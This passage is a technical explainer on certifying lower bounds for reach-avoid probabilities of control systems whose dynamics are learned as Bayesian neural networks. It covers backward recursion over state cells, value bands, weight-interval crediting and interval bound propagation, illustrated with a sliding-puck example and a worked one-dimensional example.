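# Lower Bounds on Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics by Backward Dynamic Programming over a State Partition

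## What probability is being bounded, and for what kind of system?

A reach-avoid probability is the chance that a moving system enters a goal region within a set number of time steps without first entering a forbidden state. Control engineers use it to judge a policy, the rule that picks the system's control input, before using that policy on a real machine. They often do not know the machine's equations of motion and have to learn a model from recorded data. The model treated here is a Bayesian neural network (BNN), a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The distribution represents the uncertainty that remains after learning from the data. The exact reach-avoid probability for such a model generally has no closed-form expression. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*,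 gave a method for computing a lower bound on it, which Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) developed further in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The method divides the state space into cells and works backward from the last time step, computing for each cell a lower bound that holds for every starting state in it.

### A learned model in a loop with a policy

The main test case of the 2023 paper is a puck that slides across a plane towards a goal, with obstacles in the way. The puck's state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. At each time step, the policy maps the state to a force with two components, one for each direction of the plane, each between −1 and 1. In the true dynamics, the position changes by 0.35 times the velocity, while the velocity loses 7 percent to friction and gains 0.07 times the force. A force therefore takes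 several steps to alter the puck's course, and the puck will slide into an obstacle if the policy reacts late.

The training procedure uses recorded transitions rather than these equations. Each transition consists of a state, a control input and the state that followed. Wicker and colleagues began with random states and forces, then added trajectories from the policy they had learned so far. For the simplest layout, with one obstacle between start and goal, they ran 15 episodes of 20 trajectories, each at most 25 steps long. They fitted a network $f^w$ to these data to predict the next state from the current state and control input. The network has six inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and four outputs, so the vector $w$ contains 554 weights and biases.

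The model and policy then form a closed loop. The policy picks an input for the current state, the network predicts the next state, and these steps repeat from the predicted state until the end of the horizon. An engineer can thus examine a policy without running the machine, which matters where trial and error is expensive. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016) considered gas turbines in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*. Turbine operators restrict exploration for fear of damage, so a better policy has to come from existing data.

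Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors compound. An ordinary network makes this worse because it returns a single prediction everywhere, including in parts of the state space where it has no data. In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues say the main reason to use a Bayesian model is that a biased model makes overconfident predictions early in learning, which can lead to unsafe exploration and a worse policy. Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions, are an older solution. They tend to give well-calibrated uncertainty, but they scale poorly to large, high-dimensional data sets, and the usual versions assume smooth dynamics, which a robot making and breaking contact with the ground does not have. A BNN is meant to represent uncertainty while keeping the capacity of a neural network.

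There is decent evidence that the uncertainty helps with learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used an ensemble of five networks, a simpler relative of a BNN, and matched a standard model-free method on a simulated running task with 125 times fewer samples. Among the models compared, a single network without uncertainty did worst. These results concern rewards, though, and are little evidence of whether the probabilities are right. For two simulated robots with larger state spaces, Wicker and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in the BNN's uncertainty and noted that it might be poorly calibrated, a problem that would carry over to any safety probability computed from the BNN.

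### The posterior and the system it defines

Training a BNN starts from a prior distribution over the weights, usually a broad Gaussian. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weight vectors $w$ that predict the recorded transitions $\mathcal{D}$ well and lowers that of the others, which gives the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. Because the network is nonlinear, the posterior has no closed form, so practitioners approximate it. The 2023 paper uses two approximations.

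Variational inference fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights to the posterior by minimising a measure of the divergence between the two. Sampling from the fitted Gaussian takes little compute, but the method tends to understate uncertainty.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses simulated mechanics to guide a random walk through weight space. The walk's long-run distribution is the posterior. The method requires no assumption about the posterior's shape and returns a finite set of sampled weight vectors, 500 for the puck with one obstacle.

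From here on, "the posterior" means the approximation the practitioner uses. Different training methods produce different posteriors from the same data, and therefore different reach-avoid probabilities, so a bound computed for one posterior need not hold for another.

The system to be analysed is the closed loop of BNN and policy, with noise added at each step:

$$x_k = f^{w}(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

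Here $x_k$ is the $n$-dimensional state at time step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, and $\pi_k$ is the policy, which may change between time steps. The noise $v_k$ is Gaussian and independent across dimensions, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each.

The randomness in the equation comes from the noise and the weights. The noise represents variation in the system itself, which more data would not remove, while the spread of the weights represents uncertainty about the dynamics, which in principle vanishes as data accumulate. The noise term is fairly restrictive because it has the same variance in every state. Depeweg and colleagues considered additive Gaussian noise too limited for many real systems, so they also gave the network a random input, which let unobserved influences such as gusts of wind act differently in different states. The method of Wicker and colleagues covers only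 models without this extra input.

### One step: the transition kernel

For a fixed weight vector, the next state has a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's output. Averaging these Gaussians over the posterior gives the predictive distribution of the next state $\bar{x}$, given the current state $x$ and control input $u$:

$$p(\bar{x} \mid (x,u), \mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(\bar{x} \mid f^{w}(x,u), \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

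The predictive density is a mixture of Gaussians, so it may not look like a single Gaussian. If half of the posterior's weight vectors send the puck left of an obstacle and half send it right, the density has two peaks with a gap at the obstacle.

The transition kernel $T(X \mid x, u)$ is the probability that the next state lands in a given set $X$. The direct way to write it is to integrate the predictive density over that set:

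$$T(X \mid x,u) = \int_X p(\bar{x} \mid (x,u), \mathcal{D})\, d\bar{x}.$$

Swapping the order of the two integrals, which Fubini's theorem permits, gives the same number as an integral over weights:

$$T(X \mid x,u) = \int \left[ \int_X \mathcal{N}\big(\bar{x} \mid f^{w}(x,u), \sigma^2 I\big)\, d\bar{x} \right] p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The bracketed term is the probability of landing in $X$ if $w$ were the true weight vector, and the outer integral averages this probability over the posterior. Suppose there were only two weight vectors, with posterior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the puck would land in $X$ with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The kernel would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

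The weight form is what makes a lower bound possible, because every term in the average is non-negative and leaving out some weight vectors cannot increase the total. If every weight vector in a set is certain to send the puck where it should go, the posterior probability of that set, after allowing for the noise, is a lower bound on the true probability.

### Many steps: the reach-avoid probability

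A reach-avoid problem needs a goal region $G$, a safe set $S$ that does not overlap with $G$, and a horizon of $N$ time steps. For the puck, $G$ is a small region of the plane, and $S$ contains the permitted states that lie outside both the goal and the obstacles. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x_0$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$P_{\text{reach}}(G, S, x_0, [0,N] \mid \pi) = \Pr\big[\exists k \in [0,N]:\ x_k \in G \ \text{and}\ x_{k'} \in S \ \text{for all}\ 0 \le k' < k \,\big|\, x_0, \pi\big].$$

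To succeed, the puck must be in the goal at some time step up to $N$ and in the safe set at every earlier step. A puck that starts in the goal succeeds with probability 1. A puck that moves safely for all $N$ steps but never reaches the goal fails, just like one that hits an obstacle. The puck doesn't have to stay in the goal, because nothing after its first arrival affects the outcome. Only the states at the time steps count, so a puck that clips an obstacle between two steps is still considered safe.

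Because $G$ and $S$ do not overlap, a successful trajectory first reaches $G$ at exactly one time step. The reach-avoid probability is therefore the sum, over time steps 0 to $N$, of the probability that the trajectory first reaches $G$ at that step with only safe states before it.

Computing this sum forward in time becomes difficult at the second step. The first prediction starts from a known state but produces a distribution over states, which the next prediction must pass through a nonlinear network with random weights. The result has no closed form, even when the posterior over the weights is Gaussian. Simulating many trajectories and counting the successes gives a statistical estimate, but only for the starting states simulated. To get a bound that holds for every state in a region, Wicker and colleagues run the calculation backward from the goal.

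### Fresh weights at every step

The predictive distribution averages over the posterior separately at each time step, so a simulation that follows the definition must draw a new weight vector for every step of a trajectory, as Wicker and colleagues point out in a remark. The real puck obeys one law of motion throughout, but redrawing the weights makes the process Markov, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and the time step. If the weights were drawn once per trajectory, the motion so far would give information about which weights were drawn, and two trajectories that met at the same state could have different reach-avoid probabilities from there on. The backward recursion needs the Markov property because it assigns each state a single value at each time step. Keeping the weights fixed would require running the recursion separately for each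 weight vector and averaging the results.

The probability of success can depend heavily on whether the simulation draws the weights once or redraws them at every step. For example, suppose there are two equally likely weight vectors and no noise. The first keeps the puck safe and brings it to the goal at step $N$, while the second moves it from any safe state into an obstacle in one step. If the simulation draws the weights once, the puck succeeds with probability 0.5 for any $N$. If it redraws them at every step, the puck succeeds only if the first vector is drawn $N$ times in a row, which has probability $0.5^N$, less than one in a thousand for ten steps. Redrawing can also raise the probability. If the first vector instead moves the puck into the goal in one step and the second leaves it where it is, drawing once still gives 0.5, but redrawing gives $1 - 0.5^N$. A lower bound on one of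 these probabilities is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the other.

Papers differ on whether to redraw the weights at each step. Wicker and colleagues cite Depeweg and colleagues as a precedent for redrawing, and that paper's transition density does average over the weights at each step. Its simulation algorithm, however, draws a weight vector at the start of each trajectory and keeps it to the end. Chua and colleagues tried both conventions with their ensemble, and associated the fixed draw with the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. They found that the choice of method for propagating uncertainty made only a minor difference to performance. But they measured reward, and their planner replanned from the observed state at every step, which limits how far prediction errors can accumulate. A safety probability over a long horizon is computed without such corrections,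 and the gap between the two conventions can widen with each step.

### Where the method came from

The backward recursion predates its use with neural networks. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) studied systems whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous quantities. Its running example is a group of rooms in which at most one heater can be on at a time. The paper writes the probability of staying safe as the expected value of a product with one factor per time step, which equals 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise. Dynamic programming, which solves the problem one step at a time from the end, then yields the probability and the policy that maximises it. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extended the approach from staying safe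 to reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states.

Both papers take the transition kernel as given. For a BNN, the kernel is itself an integral that no one can evaluate exactly, and the method for bounding it came from research on adversarial inputs, which are inputs someone has changed slightly to mislead a network. In 2020, Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska published a way to compute a lower bound on the probability that a BNN's output stays within safe limits for every input in a small region. Their method dealt with one prediction at a time. In 2021, the same four, joined by Paoletti and by Abate, first author of the 2008 paper, applied it at every cell and time step of the dynamic-programming recursion. The 2021 paper also included a way to train neural-network policies that raise the bound. The 2023 version added a numerical search for the best control input in each cell, and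 experiments on how the bound changes with the choice of posterior approximation and the depth of the network.

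## How is the bound computed backward in time, cell by cell?

The calculation begins at the horizon, time step $N$, where the probability of success is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. One step earlier, the probability of success from a safe state is the probability of moving into the goal. Two steps earlier, it is the average of the one-step probabilities over all possible next states. Repeating this back to time step 0 gives the reach-avoid probability. For a BNN, Wicker and colleagues replace each of these averages with a lower bound that holds for every state in a cell.

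### The exact recursion

The value function $V_k(x)$ is the reach-avoid probability for a trajectory that is in state $x$ at time step $k$. It satisfies

$$V_N(x)=\mathbf 1_G(x),\qquad V_k(x)=\mathbf 1_G(x)+\mathbf 1_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(\bar x)\,p\big(\bar x\mid (x,\pi_k(x)),\mathcal D\big)\,d\bar x .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_G(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ is in the goal region and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf 1_S(x)$ is defined the same way for the safe set. The integral is the expected value of $V_{k+1}$ at the next state $\bar x$, under the BNN's predictive distribution given $x$ and the policy's control input at $x$. A state in the goal therefore has value 1, a state inside an obstacle has value 0, and a safe state has the average value of the states that may follow it.

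This gives the reach-avoid probability by backward induction. If a trajectory is in a safe state $x$ at step $k$ and has not reached the goal, it succeeds exactly when it succeeds from its next state $\bar x$. If $V_{k+1}$ is correct for every state, the probability of that is $V_{k+1}(\bar x)$, regardless of the trajectory's earlier states, because the process is Markov. Averaging over $\bar x$ gives $V_k(x)$. Since $V_N$ is correct, so is every earlier $V_k$, down to $V_0$. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) gives the same kind of recursion for general Markov processes.

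For a BNN the recursion has no closed form, because each step back adds another integral over a predictive density that we can't evaluate exactly. The problem appears even in a simple model where the state is a single number, $f^w(x)=wx$, and $w$ has a normal distribution. The next state is then normal too, and $V_{N-1}(x)$ is a difference between two values of the normal distribution function. But $V_{N-2}(x)$ is the integral of that expression against another normal density, which has no known closed form.

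The recursion is usually approximated on a grid. *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (2015) described gridding the states and control inputs, and computing backward from the indicator of the target, as the only established way to approximate it. An ordinary grid approximation may be too high in some places and too low in others, but a guaranteed bound requires the error to go in a known direction. That direction depends on the property. As *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains, a lower bound on a reach-avoid probability requires a lower bound on its value function, whereas in that paper's formulation a lower bound on the probability of merely staying safe requires an upper bound on the corresponding function.

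### One number per cell

The method divides $S\cup G$ into a finite set $Q$ of cells and writes $z(x)$ for the cell that contains the state $x$. For each cell $q$ and time step $k$, it computes a certified lower bound $K_k(q)$ on $V_k(x)$ that holds for every $x$ in $q$. Each cell lies wholly in $G$ or wholly in $S$. If a grid box crosses the edge of an obstacle, the safe choice is to give it the value 0. States outside both $S$ and $G$ must also have the value 0, although the paper's definition of $z$ omits this.

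At the horizon, $K_N(q)$ is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for all others. At earlier steps, $K_k(q)$ has to bound the expected next-step value from below for the least favourable state in the cell. The noise complicates this because a Gaussian variable can take any value, so that every state has some chance, however tiny, of ending up anywhere. Wicker and colleagues therefore fix a noise level $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and set

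$$\epsilon=\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(\eta),$$

where erf is the error function. This choice makes the noise in each state dimension fall between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with probability $\eta$. The noise is independent across the $n$ dimensions, so it falls in the box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n$ with probability $\eta^n$, and the method counts every outcome outside the box as a failure. In the experiments $\eta$ is 0.99, which makes $\epsilon$ about 2.58 standard deviations. The puck has four state dimensions, so $\eta^n$ is about 0.961.

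The method groups the possible next states by value instead of by position, because the recursion needs only the value of the place where the trajectory lands. Grouping by position would require computing, for every other cell $q'$, the posterior probability of the weights that send all of $q$ into $q'$. This probability would usually be close to zero, because even a single weight vector spreads the states of $q$, with their noise, over several neighbouring cells. Those cells often have similar values, so they can fall in the same group.

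### Value bands

Thresholds $0=v_0\le v_1\le\dots\le v_{n_p}=1$ divide the range of possible probabilities into $n_p$ bands. For each band $i$, the projecting weight set contains the weight vectors that send the whole cell into that band:

$$H_{k,i}^{q,\pi,\epsilon}=\big\{w:\ v_{i-1}\le K_{k+1}\big(z(f^w(x,\pi_k(x))+\gamma)\big)\le v_i\ \ \text{for all } x\in q,\ \gamma\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n\big\}.$$

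Here $\gamma$ is a possible value of the noise. A weight vector belongs to the set only if every state in $q$, after one step of the network and any noise from the box, arrives in a cell whose certified value lies between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. The recursion over cells is then

$$K_k(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\subseteq G,\\ \eta^n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}v_{i-1}\,P\big(H_{k,i}^{q,\pi,\epsilon}\big) & \text{if } q\subseteq S.\end{cases}$$

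$P$ is the posterior probability of a set of weight vectors, here the projecting weight set. Multiplying this probability by $\eta^n$ gives a lower bound on the probability that the next state has a value in band $i$, for every starting state in $q$. Each band contributes this bound times its lower end $v_{i-1}$, because some states in the band may have values no higher than that. The bottom band contributes nothing, since $v_0=0$. A weight vector whose next states all have values exactly at a threshold would fall into two bands but must count only once.

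Using the upper end of each band would make the bound invalid. With a single band from 0 to 1, every weight vector qualifies, so every safe cell would get the value $\eta^n$ even if no trajectory could reach the goal. In their theorem on choosing the best control input, Wicker and colleagues print the upper end $v_i$ where their formula for a fixed policy has the lower end $v_{i-1}$. This must be a misprint, because they also state in the theorem that the result is a lower bound.

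For a real network, the projecting weight set is too complicated to compute. Wicker and colleagues fill part of it with weight intervals, checking that every weight vector in each interval sends the cell to states of sufficient value. The union of these intervals is the certified weight set. Missing some suitable weight vectors only lowers $K_k(q)$.

Because each band has an upper limit, adding thresholds can make the bound worse. Suppose that a weight interval sends the cell to states with values between 0.6 and 0.9. With one threshold at 0.5, these values all lie in the upper band, so the interval's probability is multiplied by 0.5. With a second threshold at 0.8, the values span two bands, so the interval belongs to neither projecting weight set and its probability is multiplied by 0. Dropping the upper limit and multiplying each interval's probability by the highest threshold that all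 its next states reach avoids this, and the result is still a lower bound.

### The algorithm with two bands

Wicker and colleagues state Algorithm 1 for two bands, $[0,v_1]$ and $[v_1,1]$. No probability exceeds 1, so the upper band loses only the straddling intervals that dip below $v_1$. The inputs are the BNN, the policy, the regions, the partition, the horizon, a number of samples $n_s$, a weight margin $\rho_w$ and a distance $\rho_x$ in state space. The steps are as follows.

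1. For every time step, set $K_k(q)=1$ for cells inside $G$ and $K_k(q)=0$ for all others (line 1).
2. Go backward through the time steps and, at each one, through all the cells outside $G$ (lines 2 and 3). The printed loop runs from $N$ to 1, but each pass reads $K_{k+1}$ and the final answer is $K_0$, so $k$ has to run from $N-1$ to 0.
3. Set $v_1$ to the largest value that $K_{k+1}$ takes within a distance $\rho_x$ of the cell (line 4).
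4. Start with an empty certified weight set $\bar H$ (line 5).
5. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior and form the weight interval $\hat H=[w'-\rho_w,\,w'+\rho_w]$, in which each weight may differ from its sampled value by up to $\rho_w$ (lines 6 to 8).
6. Compute a box $\bar X$ that contains every next state for any starting state in $q$, any weight vector in $\hat H$ and any noise in the noise box (line 9).
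7. Find the smallest $K_{k+1}$ among the cells that $\bar X$ touches. If it is at least $v_1$, add $\hat H$ to $\bar H$, and otherwise discard $\hat H$ (lines 10 and 11). Repeat from step 5 until there have been $n_s$ draws.
8. Remove any overlaps between the accepted intervals, so that no weight vector counts twice (line 14).
9. Set $K_k(q)$ to $v_1\,\eta^n$ times the posterior probability of $\bar H$ (line 15).

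Suppose the posterior for the puck consists of 500 equally likely weight vectors, the weight margin is zero, and the algorithm tests each vector once. If $v_1=1$ and 450 vectors pass, the certified value is $0.9\times0.961\approx0.865$. Once the computation reaches time 0, the table contains certified values for all cells and time steps. The bound for a starting state $x_0$ is the entry $K_0(z(x_0))$.

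Raising the threshold $v_1$ gives each accepted interval more credit, but fewer intervals pass. At $v_1=0$ every interval passes and the certified value is 0. At $v_1=1$ an interval passes only if it takes the whole cell straight into the goal, because no cell outside the goal can have a value above $\eta^n$.

Wicker and colleagues say that using the largest nearby value as the threshold worked well in practice, and that the bound holds for any threshold. The rule can still give a poor bound, because it requires every next state to be as good as the best state near the cell. It is weakest close to the goal. Any cell within $\rho_x$ of $G$ gets $v_1=1$ at every time step, so its certified value counts only trajectories that enter the goal in the next step, no matter how much time is left.

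Trying several thresholds and keeping the best result would be an easy improvement, since each result is a valid lower bound. It would add little computation, because most of the work is in computing the box $\bar X$, which does not depend on $v_1$. Another method gives a bound at least as good as the best threshold's without choosing a threshold.

### Crediting each weight interval separately

By step 7, the algorithm has found the smallest value in the interval's output box, yet it uses this number only to accept or reject the interval. The number can serve directly as the interval's credit. Let $\hat H_1,\dots,\hat H_m$ be weight intervals that do not overlap, with output boxes $\bar X_1,\dots,\bar X_m$, and let

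$$\kappa_j=\min_{x\in\bar X_j}K_{k+1}(z(x))$$

be the smallest certified value that box $j$ touches, or 0 if the box extends outside $S\cup G$. If the weight vector lies in $\hat H_j$ and the noise lies in the noise box, the next state lies in $\bar X_j$ and has a value of at least $\kappa_j$. The weights and the noise are independent, so this happens with probability $\eta^n P(\hat H_j)$, where $P(\hat H_j)$ is the posterior probability of the interval. The intervals do not overlap, so their contributions add up, and all other outcomes contribute at least 0. This gives, for a cell in the safe set,

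$$K_k(q)=\eta^n\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\hat H_j)\,\kappa_j .$$

With the same intervals and the same values at step $k+1$, a single threshold gives

$$\eta^n\sum_{j:\,\kappa_j\ge v_1}P(\hat H_j)\,v_1 .$$

The interval-by-interval form is never lower. An interval that passes the threshold contributes $P(\hat H_j)\,v_1$ to the second sum and $P(\hat H_j)\,\kappa_j$ to the first, and $\kappa_j$ is at least $v_1$. An interval that fails contributes nothing to the second sum but may still contribute to the first. The same holds for any number of bands, because the $\kappa_j$ of an interval in a band is at least the band's lower end. The advantage carries over to earlier time steps, since higher values at step $k+1$ cannot lower the $\kappa_j$ at step $k$.

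This requires little extra computation. The algorithm has to keep the intervals it would otherwise discard and remove the overlaps among all of them, but it does not have to send anything through the network again.

A closely related formula appears in work on adversarial inputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound a BNN's average prediction over a whole region $T$ of inputs. For the predicted probability of class $c$, their Proposition 2 gives the lower bound

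$$\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\,w\in J_i}\sigma_c(f^w(x))+\sigma^L\Big(1-\sum_i P(J_i)\Big),$$

where the $J_i$ are disjoint weight intervals, $\sigma_c$ turns the network's output into a probability for class $c$, and $\sigma^L$ is the lowest value that this probability can take. Each interval counts with its worst output, and the posterior probability that no interval covers counts with the lowest possible value. Replacing $T$ by the cell $q$ and $\sigma_c$ by the certified value at the next step, and setting $\sigma^L$ to 0, gives the interval-by-interval form, apart from the factor $\eta^n$ for the noise. The proposition holds for any family of disjoint intervals, without sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that is why it needs no threshold.

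The reach-avoid paper comes close to this form in its search for good control inputs. For each candidate input, Algorithm 2 of Wicker and colleagues draws weight vectors from the posterior (250 in the experiments), finds the smallest $K_{k+1}$ in the output box for each, and averages these minima. The average omits the factor $\eta^n$. This doesn't affect the choice of input, because the factor is the same for all candidates, but a certified value has to include it. A certified value also requires averaging over the posterior's weight vectors with their correct probabilities, since a random sample gives only an estimate.

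### A one-dimensional example

A system with one state coordinate and no control input can be worked through by hand. Let $f^w(x)=wx$, and let the posterior for $w$ be normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.05, so each step shrinks the state to about 0.4 of its size. The goal region is $G=[0,1)$, and the safe set consists of the cells $[1,2)$, $[2,3)$ and $[3,4)$. States below 0 or at least 4 are unsafe. The noise parameters are $\eta=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, which correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.019.

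For a cell $[a,b)$ and an interval of positive weights from $w^L$ to $w^U$, the next states including noise run from $aw^L-0.05$ up to, but not including, $bw^U+0.05$. One step from the end, only the goal has a value above 0, so all these states must lie in $[0,1)$. This requires $w^L\ge0.05/a$ and $w^U\le0.95/b$. The lower limit is at least seven standard deviations below the mean for every cell, so the probability it cuts off is negligible. The upper limit does the real work:

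- For $[1,2)$ it is $0.475$, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The weights below it have probability 0.9332, and $0.99\times0.9332\approx0.924$.
- For $[2,3)$ it is about $0.3167$, or 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. The probability is 0.0478, and the certified value is about 0.047.
- For $[3,4)$ it is $0.2375$, or 3.25 standard deviations below the mean. The probability is 0.0006, and the certified value is about 0.001.

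Two steps from the end, landing in $[1,2)$ is worth 0.924 instead of nothing, which transforms the prospects of the cell $[2,3)$. Two weight intervals cover almost the whole posterior. Weights from 0.025 to 0.3167 send all of $[2,3)$ into the goal, so this interval has $\kappa=1$ and probability 0.0478. Weights from 0.3167 to 0.65 send it to states between 0.58 and 2, some in the goal and some in $[1,2)$. The smallest value there is 0.924, and the interval has probability 0.9522. Weights above 0.65 are more than five standard deviations from the mean, so they hardly matter. The interval-by-interval form gives

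$$K_{N-2}([2,3))=0.99\times(0.0478\times1+0.9522\times0.924)\approx0.918 .$$

With the single threshold $v_1=0.924$, both intervals pass and both count with 0.924, for a total of $0.99\times0.924\approx0.915$. With $v_1=1$, only the weights that lead straight to the goal pass, and the result is $0.99\times0.0478\approx0.047$, no better than with one step left. The same calculation for the other cells gives the following values:

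| Cell | One step left | Two steps left, interval by interval | Two steps left, $v_1=0.924$ | Two steps left, $v_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[1,2)$ | 0.924 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| $[2,3)$ | 0.047 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.047 |
| $[3,4)$ | 0.001 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.001 |

With a good threshold, the values for the two outer cells come within 0.003 of those from the interval-by-interval form, but the rule in Algorithm 1 cannot find such a threshold for both cells. For $[2,3)$, a distance $\rho_x$ of at most 1 reaches no further than $[1,2)$ and gives $v_1=0.924$. Any larger distance reaches the goal and gives $v_1=1$, which lowers the certified value from 0.915 to 0.047. But $[3,4)$ needs a distance larger than 1 to reach $[1,2)$. Otherwise, the best cell in range is $[2,3)$, whose value with one step left is at most 0.047. Every choice of $\rho_x$ therefore leaves at least one of the two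 cells below 0.05. The cell next to the goal always gets $v_1=1$ and stays at 0.924, although the interval-by-interval form certifies 0.985.

Cells this wide exaggerate the problem, because a single step moves the state across a whole cell or more. They also lower the better bound. The exact probability of reaching the goal within two steps is above 0.999 from every state in $[2,3)$, but the certified bound is 0.918. Narrower cells would recover part of the difference.

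## How is a single step certified over intervals of weights?

In the one-dimensional example, two inequalities were enough to find the weights that send a cell into the goal. The puck's network has 554 weights that act together through a nonlinear layer, and no simple inequality describes which weights do this, so the algorithm checks intervals of weights one at a time.

### Probabilistic safety

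Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how probable it is that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output for every input in a given set. For a bounded set of inputs $T$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, they defined probabilistic safety as

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,Y)=\Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big[f^w(x)\in Y\ \text{for all } x\in T\big].$$

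Only the weights are random here, since the definition puts no distribution on the inputs. Each weight vector either passes for all of $T$ or fails, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior probability of the set

$$H=\{w: f^w(x)\in Y\ \text{for all } x\in T\}.$$

The probability that a weight vector gives an acceptable output for every input in $T$ cannot exceed the probability of an acceptable output at any single input in $T$, because a weight vector that works for all of $T$ also works at each point in it.

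For adversarial inputs, $T$ might contain an image and all its slightly altered versions, and $Y$ the outputs that give the same classification. In the reach-avoid step, $T$ contains the states of a cell $q$ together with the control inputs the policy may choose there. $Y$ contains the network outputs that stay in cells of sufficient certified value under any noise in the noise box. With these choices, $H$ is the projecting weight set for the upper value band.

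Computing all of $H$ is infeasible. Even for one fixed network, checking that every input in a box gives an acceptable output is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for it is fast in every case. Wicker and colleagues therefore use a fast check that may reject a good weight interval but never accepts one that contains a bad weight vector.

### From a sampled weight vector to an accepted interval

The algorithm centres each weight interval $\hat H=[w^L,w^U]$ on a sample from the posterior to find intervals where the probability is concentrated. The result is a lower bound wherever the intervals lie, as long as each has passed the check.

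The 2020 algorithm gives each weight its own margin instead of using a single margin $\rho_w$. Each margin is a factor $\gamma$ times the weight's posterior variance. This makes the interval narrow for weights that the data determine precisely, but the standard deviation would be a more natural unit. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so $\gamma=3$ gives a margin of 0.03, which is 0.3 standard deviations.

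The algorithm next bounds the control input. This step is unnecessary if the policy is a table with one entry per cell. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm passes the cell through it to obtain a box $\hat\Pi=[\pi^L,\pi^U]$ that contains $\pi_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in $q$. The rest of the calculation ignores which control input belongs to which state. For example, suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, the policy picks $u=-x$, and the dynamics network returns $x+u$. Every state moves to 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1.

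The algorithm then propagates the cell, the control inputs and the weight interval through the BNN together. This gives limits $f^L$ and $f^U$ such that

$$f^L\le f^w(x,u)\le f^U\qquad\text{for all } x\in q,\ u\in\hat\Pi,\ w\in\hat H.$$

Adding the noise box widens the bounds $f^L$ and $f^U$ by $\epsilon$ on each side in every state dimension, so the output box is $\bar X=[f^L-\epsilon,\,f^U+\epsilon]$. The algorithm accepts or rejects the weight interval according to the certified values in this box.

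### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the limits layer by layer. Let $z_j$ be the $j$-th input to a layer, $W_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $i$, and $b_i$ the neuron's bias. The neuron first computes the sum $\zeta_i=\sum_j W_{ij}z_j+b_i$ and then applies an activation function $\sigma$. In an ordinary network only the $z_j$ vary, but here the weights and biases vary as well. The product $W_{ij}z_j$ takes its smallest and largest values at corners of the rectangle $[W^L_{ij},W^U_{ij}]\times[z^L_j,z^U_j]$, so four multiplications are enough:

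$$t^L_{ij}=\min\{W^L_{ij}z^L_j,\ W^U_{ij}z^L_j,\ W^L_{ij}z^U_j,\ W^U_{ij}z^U_j\},$$

and $t^U_{ij}$ is the maximum of the same four products. The limits on the sum are

$$\zeta^L_i=\sum_j t^L_{ij}+b^L_i,\qquad \zeta^U_i=\sum_j t^U_{ij}+b^U_i.$$

If the activation function is increasing, as the usual ones are, the neuron's output lies between $\sigma(\zeta^L_i)$ and $\sigma(\zeta^U_i)$. These limits bound the inputs to the next layer.

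Take a neuron with two inputs, $z_1$ in $[0.2,0.4]$ and $z_2$ in $[-0.5,0.1]$. Let its weights lie in $[0.8,1.2]$ and $[-0.3,0.1]$ and its bias in $[0,0.1]$.

- The four products for the first input are 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48, so the term lies in $[0.16,0.48]$.
- For the second input they are 0.15, −0.05, −0.03 and 0.01, so the term lies in $[-0.05,0.15]$.
- With the bias, the sum lies in $[0.11,0.73]$. A sigmoid activation, $1/(1+e^{-\zeta})$, turns this into $[0.527,0.675]$.

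If the weights and bias were fixed at the midpoints of their intervals, the sum would lie in $[0.24,0.50]$. Uncertainty about the weights therefore accounts for more than half of the width.

These limits are exact for a single neuron in the first layer, because each quantity appears once and varies independently of the others. They can be loose in later layers, because IBP keeps only a separate interval for each neuron. For example, if two hidden neurons both return the input $x$, which lies in $[0,1]$, and the output is the difference between them, the true output is always 0, but IBP returns $[-1,1]$.

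According to Wicker and colleagues, IBP takes four forward passes through the network for each weight interval, which is little enough computation to repeat for every cell and time step.

### Linear bound propagation

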